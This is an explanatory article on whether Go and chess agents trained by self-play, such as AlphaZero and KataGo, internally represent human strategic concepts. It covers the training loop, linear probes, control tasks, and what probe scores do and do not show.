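# Human strategic concepts in Go and chess agents that learn by self-play

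## How self-play agents learn, and what counts as a human concept

In self-play, a game-playing program learns only from games against itself. Since 2017, programs trained this way have played Go and chess better than any human. They choose their moves with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings change during training, and nobody programs into it what a good position looks like. Human players judge positions using terms such as "unsafe king" in chess and "dead group" in Go. Researchers study whether anything inside the network corresponds to such terms.

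Other kinds of neural network contain human concepts. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists examples such as single units in an image classifier that respond to mountain tops or to snow, and traces of grammar in language models. It is unclear whether such networks hold these concepts because they learned from human data or because the task itself requires them. An image classifier learns from photographs that people took and sorted into categories they chose, and a language model learns from sentences that people wrote, so either could have copied human categories.

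A strong agent that never saw a human game helps to separate the two explanations. If its network computes something close to king safety, it can't have copied the idea from people, and the most likely remaining explanation is that the idea helps it win at chess. If the network lacks the idea, then either strong play needs the idea less than people think, or training never required the network to form it. The agent's strength matters because the absence of an idea from a weak program proves very little. McGrath and colleagues also had a practical motive. If the inner workings of strong networks bear no resemblance to human concepts, people have little hope of explaining those networks' decisions faithfully.

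### Enough Go and chess to follow the experiments

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes the whole group from the board. At the end, each player scores one point for every crossing their stones occupy or surround. White typically gets 7.5 extra points to compensate for moving second.

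The diagram shows the lower-left corner of a board. X is Black, O is White, and a dot is an empty point. White's outside stones are safe.

```
     a  b  c  d  e
 3   O  O  O  O  O
 2   X  X  X  X  O
 1   .  .  .  X  O
```

Black's five stones form one group, and White has filled every liberty except a1, b1 and c1. If Black moves first and plays b1, the space splits into two separate points, a1 and c1, which players call eyes. A White stone on a1 would have no liberties, and Black would still have one at c1. A White stone on c1 fails for the same reason. White would have to fill both points at once to capture the group, so it is alive, which means White cannot capture it against correct play.

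If White moves first and takes b1, the group is dead, although all five stones are still on the board. If Black replies at a1, only c1 remains as a liberty, and White captures the group by playing there. A reply at c1 loses in the same way, and if Black plays elsewhere, White can force the capture a few moves later. Whichever side takes b1, Black's group has exactly two liberties, a1 and c1, so counting liberties does not separate the living group from the dead one, because life and death depend on what correct play would lead to.

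Human Go players normally agree on which stones are dead at the end of a game and remove them before counting. The programs in this research mostly skip that step. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo, the Go program they studied, trained under rules that score the final board automatically.

Chess players first count material, the total value of each side's pieces and pawns. On the usual scale, a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. In one example position, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, while Black has a king on g8, a bishop on b7, a knight on a5 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White has eight points and Black has nine.

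Material doesn't depend on where the pieces stand. Mobility measures how freely they can move. White's rook can move to twelve squares, while Black's knight, at the edge of the board, can move to only three. King safety measures how exposed a king is to attack. Players usually want three pawns in front of their king for shelter, but in this position Black's pawns trap the king. Although Black has more material, White wins by moving the rook to d8. This is checkmate because the king has no way out and no Black piece can take the rook or block the row.

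### Who built the agents

DeepMind's original AlphaGo trained on thousands of human games before it defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, used no human games and started from random play. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The abstract of the scientific paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), describes a method without human data or guidance.

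AlphaZero followed in December of that year. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied one algorithm to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), training a separate network for each game. In chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion engine that judged positions by rules people had written, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The method is general, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on the subject, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

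DeepMind did not publish the AlphaZero networks, so others rebuilt the method in the open:

- Leela Zero is Gian-Carlo Pascutto's Go program, which trained over several years on volunteers' computers.
- Leela Chess Zero, often shortened to Lc0, is a chess program by Gary Linscott and other volunteers.
- ELF OpenGo is Facebook's Go program, and Facebook AI (2019) released 20 million of its self-play games together with 1,500 intermediate versions of the network.
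- KataGo is a Go program by David Wu, who developed it with support from the trading firm Jane Street.

KataGo reduced the computing power needed for self-play learning. Wu (2020) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Facebook had trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 for about two weeks.

### The training loop

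AlphaZero's chess network receives the last eight positions as 8×8 grids of numbers. For each position, twelve grids show where the pieces are, with one grid for each type of piece on each side, and two more record repeated positions. Seven additional grids cover information such as castling rights and the move count, which makes 119 in all, and none of them records what a piece is worth.

The network transforms this stack in twenty stages, called blocks. Each block outputs 16,384 numbers, called activations, with 256 for every square of the board. McGrath and colleagues looked for chess concepts in these activations. Two small branches, called heads, then turn the last block's activations into the network's outputs. The policy head assigns a probability to every legal move. The value head forecasts the result for the side to move as a number between −1 and 1.

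AlphaZero does not simply play the most probable move. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead from the position by growing a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. The network evaluates the new position, and the forecast feeds into the averages of all the moves that led there. At every step of the walk the search has to pick a move. KataGo's rule, which closely follows AlphaZero's, picks the move $c$ with the highest value of

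$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average forecast so far from passes through the move, $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for it, and $N(c)$ is the number of passes through it so far. The sum runs over all the moves available at that point. Suppose there are only two legal moves. The first has a probability of 0.8, an average forecast of 0.10 and 60 passes, and the second has a probability of 0.2, an average forecast of 0.05 and 4 passes. The rule gives the first move about 0.22 and the second about 0.40, so the next pass explores the second. As the second move's count grows, its bonus shrinks, and the search returns to the first move unless the second move's forecasts turn out well.

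Visits measure how much search a program does for each move. AlphaZero used 800 per move in training. With one visit, a program chooses its move from the network's output alone, so one-visit play is a convenient way to test the network separately from the search.

The search produces new move probabilities, proportional to how often it visited each move. These are usually better than the policy head's original probabilities. For example, a move that the network gave five per cent may receive half of the visits once the search finds that it wins a rook. The program picks a move from the new probabilities and repeats this for each side in turn until the game ends. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search to keep the games varied.

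When the game is over, the rules give the result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Every position from the game can now serve as a training example, with two targets attached, namely the result and the search's probabilities. Training adjusts the network's settings $\theta$ to reduce this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The loss increases when the network's forecast is wrong, when its move probabilities differ from those of the search, and when its parameters grow large. The forecast is $v$, so a forecast of 0.2 in a game that the player went on to win adds $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$ to the loss. The middle term is smallest when the policy head's probabilities, $\mathbf{p}$, match the search's, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the last term, a standard guard against fitting the examples too closely.

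The updated network plays the next games. The network guides a search that plays better than the network does alone, so learning to imitate the search makes the network stronger, and a stronger network improves the next search. Silver and colleagues repeated the update 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions each time. The chess run took nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 specialised chips. McGrath and colleagues later trained AlphaZero for a million updates and saved a copy of the network after every thousand. Researchers can use these copies, called checkpoints, to find when in training a concept appeared.

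The loss function has no term for material or king safety. If the network computes anything about them, it does so because this helped it predict game results or the search's choices. The network trains only on positions that its own games reach, and it plays both sides. If it misjudges some kind of position, its opponent does too, so few games may expose the mistake.

Search does not fully make up for this. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it depended heavily on the quality of each forecast. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging helps because errors in individual forecasts tend to cancel across a large branch of the tree, whereas Stockfish's search can carry the worst error up to the top. This argument holds for scattered errors, but not when the network is wrong in the same direction about every position in the branch.

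### What "without human games" leaves in

AlphaZero learned without human games to imitate, a book of openings, a table of solved endgames, piece values or Stockfish's hand-written features. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they did supply. The program knew the rules perfectly and used them to generate the positions in its search and to score finished games. The encoding of its inputs and moves also reflected the rules. The designers scaled the random noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game, and they ended overlong chess and shogi games as draws.

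The network's architecture is also a human input. It processes the board as a grid, and within each block each point draws only on nearby points, so information crosses the board gradually. Silver and colleagues observe that this suits Go, whose rules are the same everywhere on the board and define liberties by adjacency. It suits chess less well, because a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns behave differently on different rows. The grid contains no strategic ideas, but it probably makes compact local patterns easier to learn than long connected chains.

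KataGo's training included more human help. Wu gave the network some hand-made inputs, including liberty counts and markers for ladders (a chase that repeats one capturing threat across the board). When Wu removed the game-specific inputs and two small shortcuts for ending games, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. The network also has to predict the winning margin and who will own each point at the end of the game. The correct answers come from the rules and the final board, not from human judgement, but they steer the network towards something very close to what Go players call territory. Finding territory inside KataGo is therefore weaker evidence of independent discovery than finding king safety inside AlphaZero.

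The starting positions are another exception. In a side experiment described in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, about 70 per cent of the self-play games began from a single classical Go problem, many of them partway through solutions that people had worked out. According to KataGo's training history, its main run of 2019–2020 used no outside data for the first 117 days, then tried limited amounts in the last 40. KataGo's *Releases* puts the share of outside data for one batch of experimental networks at 5 to 10 per cent. Human games and other outside sources supplied some starting positions and some "hint" positions, where the search had to examine a surprising good move closely. KataGo still played out the games by itself.

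The public run that began in November 2020 continues from those networks, and KataGo's documentation confirms that it kept using outside data. By KataGo's count, the run had collected more than 93 million training games by April 2026. Since December 2022, the developers have also included a very small share of games that start from positions with looped groups, to fix a weakness.

AlphaZero and KataGo's networks up to the spring of 2020 were trained without human games. Later KataGo networks, including those that Wang and colleagues attacked, practised on positions that people had reached, though they did not learn by imitating human games. AlphaZero is the cleaner test of whether human ideas arise unaided. KataGo's advantage is that anyone can download it, inspect it and play against it.

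### A concept as a function

AlphaZero's moves gave an early sign of common ground with human players. Silver and colleagues took the twelve openings most popular with humans and found that AlphaZero had discovered all of them and played each one frequently at some stage of its training. But two players can choose the same move for different reasons. To test whether the network shares an idea with people, experimenters have to examine its activations, and they need a definition of the idea precise enough for a computer to check.

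McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes the network's input and returns a number. Their simplest example is the bishop pair, where the function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. The function for material returns 8 − 9 = −1 for White in the chess position above. These functions label positions without using anything from inside the network. The experimenter can then test whether the network's activations carry the same information.

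Experimenters could take richer concepts from Stockfish. Its older versions, including version 8, from which McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts, scored a position by computing many features, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and adding them up with a weight for each. People wrote the features and set the weights through a mixture of hand and automatic tuning. Each concept therefore has an exact definition that a computer can apply to hundreds of thousands of positions.

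The formulas are exact, but McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that engines contain many human concepts only in simplified, easily computed form. Stockfish relied on the sum only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending, and searched further to evaluate the others. A strong player would see that the three pawns in the example trap Black's king, while a formula that rewards pawns for standing in front of a king could count them as shelter. If a network's activations match such a formula only roughly, the network may not represent the concept, or it may represent it better than the formula does.

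Go positions are harder still to label, because no short formula decides whether a group is alive. In the corner position, the answer depends on which side moves next, even though the number of liberties is the same. To label positions as alive or dead, an experimenter needs either a program that reads out the fight or a stand-in, such as who owns the stones at the end of the game.

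## How a linear probe tests a network for a chess concept

After labelling a set of chess positions with Stockfish's formulas, an experimenter can run them through the network, record a layer's activations and try to predict the labels from those activations alone. The experimenter usually does this with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to one concept. If the probe also predicts the concept in positions outside the fitting data, the layer contains information about the concept that takes little computation to extract.

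McGrath and colleagues ran this test on AlphaZero in 2021 and published a revised account in 2022. They trained only the probe and kept the network's weights fixed.

### Concepts and positions

A concept is a function $c(\mathbf{z}^0)$ of the network's input $\mathbf{z}^0$. Some concepts, such as the bishop pair, are always 1 or 0, and others take a range of values. For mobility, Stockfish 8 scores each side by the number of squares its pieces attack, and the concept's value is the difference between the two scores.

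Stockfish 8 supplied 93 concepts in 13 families, including material, mobility, threats, king safety and the total score of the position. Many are variants of the same idea, with separate scores for each side and for the middle game and endgame. King safety, one of the more complicated concepts, depends on how many enemy pieces attack the squares around the king, what type they are, and how well pawns shelter the king. McGrath and colleagues chose version 8 because chess writers had already described in detail how AlphaZero's play differed from it.

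McGrath and colleagues also wrote 116 functions of their own, mostly for narrower features. One returns "yes" if a knight attacks two pieces of greater value at once. Another returns "yes" if the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn.

The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human chess. AlphaZero never trained on these games. After removing duplicate positions, the researchers drew 100,000 positions at random to fit each numerical concept, 30,000 to tune the probe and another 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts they used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions, which left as few as 50,363 for fitting when a concept was rare. They used the same collection for every checkpoint, so a change in a probe's score can't come from a change in the positions. But the scores describe the network on positions that people reach, which may differ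 from those in its own games.

### Fitting the probe

For a numerical concept, the probe's prediction is $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of a block's 16,384 activations, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each of them and $b$ is a constant. Fitting means finding the weights and the constant that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i| + \lambda |b|$$

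Here $N$ is the number of positions and $c_n$ is the concept's value in position $n$. The first term is the average squared error. The rest is an L1 penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the probe is sparse, meaning it uses only a small fraction of the activations. Without a penalty, a probe with 16,384 adjustable weights could fit accidental patterns in its 100,000 positions. McGrath and colleagues tried values of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for $\lambda$ and kept whichever worked best on the tuning positions.

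For a yes-or-no concept, the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. The probe's answer is "yes" if that number exceeds 0.5. The values of $\lambda$ for these concepts were 0.01 and 0.1.

The researchers fitted a new probe for every combination of concept, block and checkpoint. This gives a grid of scores for each concept, with network depth on one axis and training time on the other.

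AlphaZero's network is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, applied the method to downloadable Leela Chess Zero networks, which have almost the same architecture. They tested eight concepts and a set of random labels at 12 stages of training, and the results closely resembled those for AlphaZero.

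### Scoring the probe

For numerical concepts, the score is the coefficient of determination, $r^2$. It compares the probe's squared errors on the test positions with the errors of a trivial rival that always predicts the concept's average value, $\bar{c}$:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

The probe's prediction for test position $m$ is $\hat{c}_m$. Suppose there are only four test positions:

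| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Prediction | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The probe's squared errors add up to 0.5. Guessing the average true value, 0, every time would give squared errors that add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The probe's score is 1 − 0.5/20 = 0.975. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

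For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled the accuracy so that guessing also scores 0. The score is twice the fraction of correct answers, minus one, so a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.8.

### Why a probe can succeed when no layer adds information

A probe can score higher on a deep layer than on the raw input, even though no layer can add information about the concept. The network's input already contains the whole position, and every concept is a function of that input. Processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else, a result known as the data processing inequality.

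The explanation is that a linear probe can extract only some of the information in front of it. Take a White rook on d8 or d7 and a Black king on g8 or g7, with nothing between them. The king is in check in two of the four combinations, d8 with g8 and d7 with g7. A probe on the raw input has one weight for each piece on each square, so its sum for a position is a rook weight plus a king weight. The sums for the two checks add up to

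$$(r_{d8} + k_{g8}) + (r_{d7} + k_{g7})$$

The sums for the two positions without check contain the same four weights as the sums for the two positions with check, so both pairs add up to the same total. No choice of weights can therefore put both checks above a threshold and both of the other positions below it. If the network computes an activation that is high whenever a rook attacks the king, a probe can detect these checks with a single weight.

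McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to use. In their 2022 paper, they connect $r^2$ to predictive V-information, a formal measure that counts only the information an observer with limited computing ability can extract. If the observer can use only linear functions, the measure is proportional to the $r^2$ of the best linear function. A rising $r^2$ then means the network has made the concept more accessible.

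### Controls

A good score means little unless we know how well the same probe would do without the network's training. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the raw input and to the untrained network, whose settings were random. Even an untrained network spreads the input over many more numbers, some of which may help a probe by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on the activations of a language model with random settings predicted, better than chance, whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The paper recommends comparing every result with one from a randomised copy of the network, and the AlphaZero study includes this comparison.

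McGrath and colleagues also replaced the concept's values with random numbers, and the probes scored zero everywhere. This was almost certain to happen, because when each position has its own unrelated random number, nothing a probe learns from one set of positions helps it predict the numbers for another. The result confirms that the scoring works, but it doesn't measure how much a probe could learn by itself.

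Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control for that purpose. They probed a language model for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In their control task, each word received a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, but a probe can still succeed by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control:

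- A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0.
- A probe that was itself a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5.

The more powerful probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task and could learn arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the language model. This supports using a linear probe for AlphaZero.

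But selectivity depends on the choice of control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has one label in the control, so the control tests only memorisation. Chess also has no direct equivalent of a word that recurs across examples. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used a different control for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They kept the real labels but rearranged the cells of each board, which preserves the information but destroys the connections that matter in the game. Selectivity is then the accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on scrambled ones.

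A control can also test for one particular shortcut. A probe on a language model, for example, might detect only how far the model has got in its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for this by giving all hidden states at the same point in the reasoning the same random label. A chess version could give all positions with the same number of pieces the same random label, since many concepts vary with the stage of the game.

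In board games, high selectivity is weaker evidence that a network encodes the property itself than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, suggests. If the probe relies on a pattern that usually accompanies the concept, scrambling the board may destroy that pattern too, and selectivity will still be high.

### What a high score does not show

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may detect something correlated with a concept rather than the concept itself. For example, a probe for king safety might partly detect whether the queens are still on the board, because attacks on the king are usually more dangerous with queens. Testing the probe on new positions does not reveal this, because the same correlation holds there.

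An experiment on an image classifier suggests how large the effect can be. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe for each of 148 concepts, such as "horse". They then collected pictures without a horse that the probe had labelled "horse", and trained a second probe with those pictures in place of the real horses. Across all the concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81 per cent of the time and the second set 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, although the second set were trained without any examples of their concepts. These probes had only 100 training pictures each and no penalty on their weights, so the figures probably overstate the risk for AlphaZero, but nobody can tell how large that risk is from a probe's accuracy.

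Researchers can look for such substitutes by changing the circumstances in which they normally occur. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on standard chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Their network had not learned by self-play. Accuracy for knight outposts, which are strong advanced squares for a knight, fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But probes fitted on Chess960 itself reached only 72.5 per cent, so the probes' reliance on standard patterns cannot explain the whole drop. The network plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess and may represent those positions less clearly. The study also had only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept.

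Even a probe that finds the right concept does not show that the network uses it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a chess network that learned from human games to predict the moves of players at a chosen rating. Probes for 172 concepts were about 96 per cent accurate at every rating setting. But in positions chosen because the lowest setting blunders and higher ones find the best move, Maia-2 picked the best move 14.4 per cent of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4 per cent between 1800 and 1999.

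The way an experimenter fits a probe also affects whether it finds something the network uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse probes along directions in which the activations vary independently. For each direction, the fitted weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance between that direction and the concept, $\sigma^2$ is the direction's variance and $n$ is the number of examples. Without a penalty, $\lambda$ is zero. A direction that hardly varies then gets a huge weight from a tiny chance covariance, because the formula divides by almost nothing.

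Emneby and colleagues tested whether the language model Llama-2-7B uses the direction found by a probe for people's birth years. They took the activation along that direction for one person and inserted it while the model processed another person's name. If the model used the direction, its prediction should have moved towards the first person's decade of birth. The probe without a penalty predicted birth years most accurately, but inserting the activation along its direction had no more effect than leaving the model alone. With a suitable penalty on the probe's squared weights, the error after the insertion fell by about half. This only partly supports McGrath and colleagues' decision to use a penalty, because they used an L1 penalty and chose its strength by accuracy, whereas Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the strength by the effect of such insertions.

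*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in a language model. The features that mattered most to a truth-detecting probe overlapped by only about 12 per cent with those that most affected the model's answers.

McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. They considered changing a concept directly in a position to see the effect, but changing one chess concept can change others. For example, if a queen shields its own king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Editing the network's activations avoids this problem, but may push the network into a state it never reaches in play.

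### What a low score does not show

A probe can also miss a concept that the network represents. McGrath and colleagues give the example of 64 activations, one for each square, that are each positive if the side to move can capture the enemy queen on that square. To use all 64 activations, a probe needs a weight for each, and every weight adds to the sparsity penalty.

The penalty on weights makes the probe leave out squares where a capturable queen is rare, even though the activations there are just as informative. Suppose a square's activation and the concept both equal 1 when a queen on that square can be captured. Giving the square a small weight $w$ reduces the average squared error by at most $2pw$, where $p$ is the fraction of positions with a capturable queen there, and adds $\lambda w$ to the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the weight is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 0.005, or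 one position in 200, so every rarer square gets zero weight. Larger activations lower this threshold, but the bias towards common squares remains.

AlphaZero's results for material show this effect. With fixed piece values, the difference in material is an exact weighted sum of the input grids, but computing it from them takes about 600 weights, one for each type of piece on each square where it can stand. The sparse probes could predict it well only after the network had been trained. A rising score therefore partly reflects that the network has gathered scattered information into a few activations.

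Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes matched their concepts better when the probes applied the same weights everywhere in the image. McGrath and colleagues suggest replacing their own method with one of several that are more flexible.

A low score may also reflect how the experimenter defined the concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The AlphaZero study avoided this problem because the network's input and the concepts are both always defined from the viewpoint of the side to move.

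For these reasons, no value of $r^2$ marks the point at which a network has a concept. McGrath and colleagues instead compare probes across blocks and checkpoints. They fit every probe in the same way, so any difference in score must come from the network, and they regard a sharp jump to a high score as better evidence than a high score alone. This addresses the worry that the probe computes the concept itself, but the probe may still be detecting a correlated feature, which could emerge at the same point in training as the concept.

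## Which chess concepts AlphaZero learns, and when

Most of the chess concepts that McGrath and colleagues tested became readable in AlphaZero's network at about the same point in training. Many of the probes' scores stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps (each step is one update of the network's settings), then rose sharply. At about the same time as this rise, king safety and mobility began to matter for the network's forecasts, which had until then depended mainly on material, and the network came to assign high probabilities to the openings that people play.

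### Concepts by depth and training step

McGrath and colleagues draw each concept's scores as a surface over the million training steps and the network's 20 blocks. They call this a what–when–where plot. Two edges of the surface show the scores for the controls, which are the raw input and the untrained network. If the surface is low at those two edges and high elsewhere, training has made the concept easier to extract.

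In many of the plots, the score stays nearly flat until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it climbs quickly over the early blocks and typically levels off by block 10, so the network seems to finish computing most of these concepts halfway through its 20 blocks. The other ten blocks either select a move or compute something not on the list of concepts.

After a million training steps, the best probe for Stockfish's total score of a position reads AlphaZero's block 10 and has an $r^2$ above 0.75. Much of that score is material. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, estimated that material accounts for 57 per cent of the variation in the hand-written score of a later Stockfish version. A probe could therefore predict the total score fairly well while missing many of the subtler features, so this result doesn't show that AlphaZero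 broadly agrees with Stockfish about what makes a position good.

The score for whether the opponent threatens mate in one behaves differently, rising through the whole network instead of levelling off, so the later blocks are apparently still computing it. Because the answer depends on a move not yet played, McGrath and colleagues regard the result as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead without using the search.

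AlphaZero learns some concepts late even though people find them simple. A beginner can see at a glance whether a player still has both bishops, but *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that the bishop pair is clearest very late in training, in the network's middle to late blocks. The raw input already shows where the bishops are, so the network may gain little from combining this information into a compact signal until it plays well enough for the pair to affect results.

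### The largest errors involved a queen

The probe for the total score was badly wrong in a few positions. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions with the worst 0.05 per cent of errors. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange.

Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen, and White can recapture. A formula that counts the pieces on the board puts White a queen behind, although material will be level one move later. This error does little harm in Stockfish, which searches until the exchange is over before it relies on the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, and the network has to predict the result from that position. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network therefore learned to take the recapture into account. If they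 are right, the probe's predictions differed from Stockfish's scores in these positions because AlphaZero's network evaluated them more accurately than the formula did.

Other kinds of chess network can also recognise threats without searching. Pálsson and Björnsson studied the neural network in Stockfish 14.1, which evaluates positions but has no policy head. They selected positions where the network and the hand-written formula differed on which side had a clear advantage. The network was usually better at judging forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote, so a network can evidently learn to anticipate tactics without learning to choose moves.

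### Which concepts predict the forecast

A probe predicts a concept from the network's activations. To find out which concepts go with a good or bad forecast, McGrath and colleagues fitted a second model that predicts the value head's output from the concepts:

$$\hat{v}(\mathbf{z}^0) = \tanh\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}(\mathbf{z}^0) + b\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}(\mathbf{z}^0)$ is a list of concept values for the position, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each concept, and $b$ is a constant. The $\tanh$ function maps the sum to between −1 and 1, the same range as AlphaZero's forecasts. The researchers chose the weights that minimized the average absolute error over 100,000 positions. They repeated the fit at successive checkpoints of three training runs that started from different random settings.

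They first used only the differences in how many pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens each side had. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives AlphaZero's implied piece values. For example, if the pawn's weight were 0.2 and the rook's 1.0, a rook would be worth five pawns. With $b = 0$, the predicted forecast would be $\tanh(0.2) \approx 0.20$ for a player one pawn ahead and $\tanh(1.0) \approx 0.76$ for a player one rook ahead. An extra pawn on top of the rook would raise the forecast only to 0.83, because the player is already close to winning.

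In the real fits, the piece values approached the textbook ones after about 128,000 training steps. Nobody had given AlphaZero these values, so this is good evidence that they reflect the game itself and not just human habit. Pálsson and Björnsson found that piece values in Stockfish 14.1's neural network are also close to the textbook ones. They also found that the other pieces lose value relative to pawns as the game goes on, which players would expect, since an extra pawn often decides an endgame.

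McGrath and colleagues then replaced the piece counts with six broad Stockfish concepts:

- material
- imbalance, which rewards particular combinations of pieces, especially the bishop pair
- mobility
- king safety
- space, which measures how much of the centre is secure for a side's own pieces
- threats

Dividing each concept by its standard deviation made its weight comparable with the others. At the start of training, no weight differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space were the first to become significant, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed only after 8,000 steps and remained small until about 32,000, when the probes' scores for these concepts also rose sharply.

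A weight can be detectable long before it is large. According to McGrath and colleagues, AlphaZero largely learns the concept of material between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and refines it afterwards.

Imbalance had a small weight at 32,000 training steps, but this soon fell back to about zero. Probes could detect imbalance in the early blocks but not in the last one, whose activations go to the value head. The network apparently computes something like imbalance in the early blocks but doesn't pass it to the value head in that form.

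*Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022) offers an explanation for why material comes first, based on how beginners win. An untrained agent plays almost at random and gives checkmate only by accident. The side with more pieces controls more squares, so it does this more often, and a count of the pieces predicts the winner even when neither side can plan. An exposed king is probably a much weaker predictor until the opponent knows how to attack it. On this account, the order in which concepts are learned depends on what decides games at each level of skill, and it would be similar for human beginners.

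### Faded concepts and unexplained patterns

Some concepts became harder to predict from AlphaZero's activations later in training. Predictions of Stockfish's threats score improved at first, then got worse as the network grew stronger. After 100,000 training steps, predictions of one of Stockfish's material scores from the later blocks also got worse.

AlphaZero was probably not forgetting about threats or material, since it was still improving at chess. Its own assessment may have become more accurate than Stockfish's formulas. The later blocks may also discard information once the network has used it, which would explain why the material score fell only there. The probes cannot distinguish between these explanations.

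Pálsson and Björnsson found that Stockfish's hand-written king safety formula contributed less than a quarter as much to explaining the neural network's evaluations as it did to explaining the hand-written score. In individual positions, the formula often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluations of the attack were more realistic. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network understands king safety but evaluates it differently. The same may be true of AlphaZero. If so, the weight on Stockfish's king safety understates how much king safety matters to AlphaZero's forecasts.

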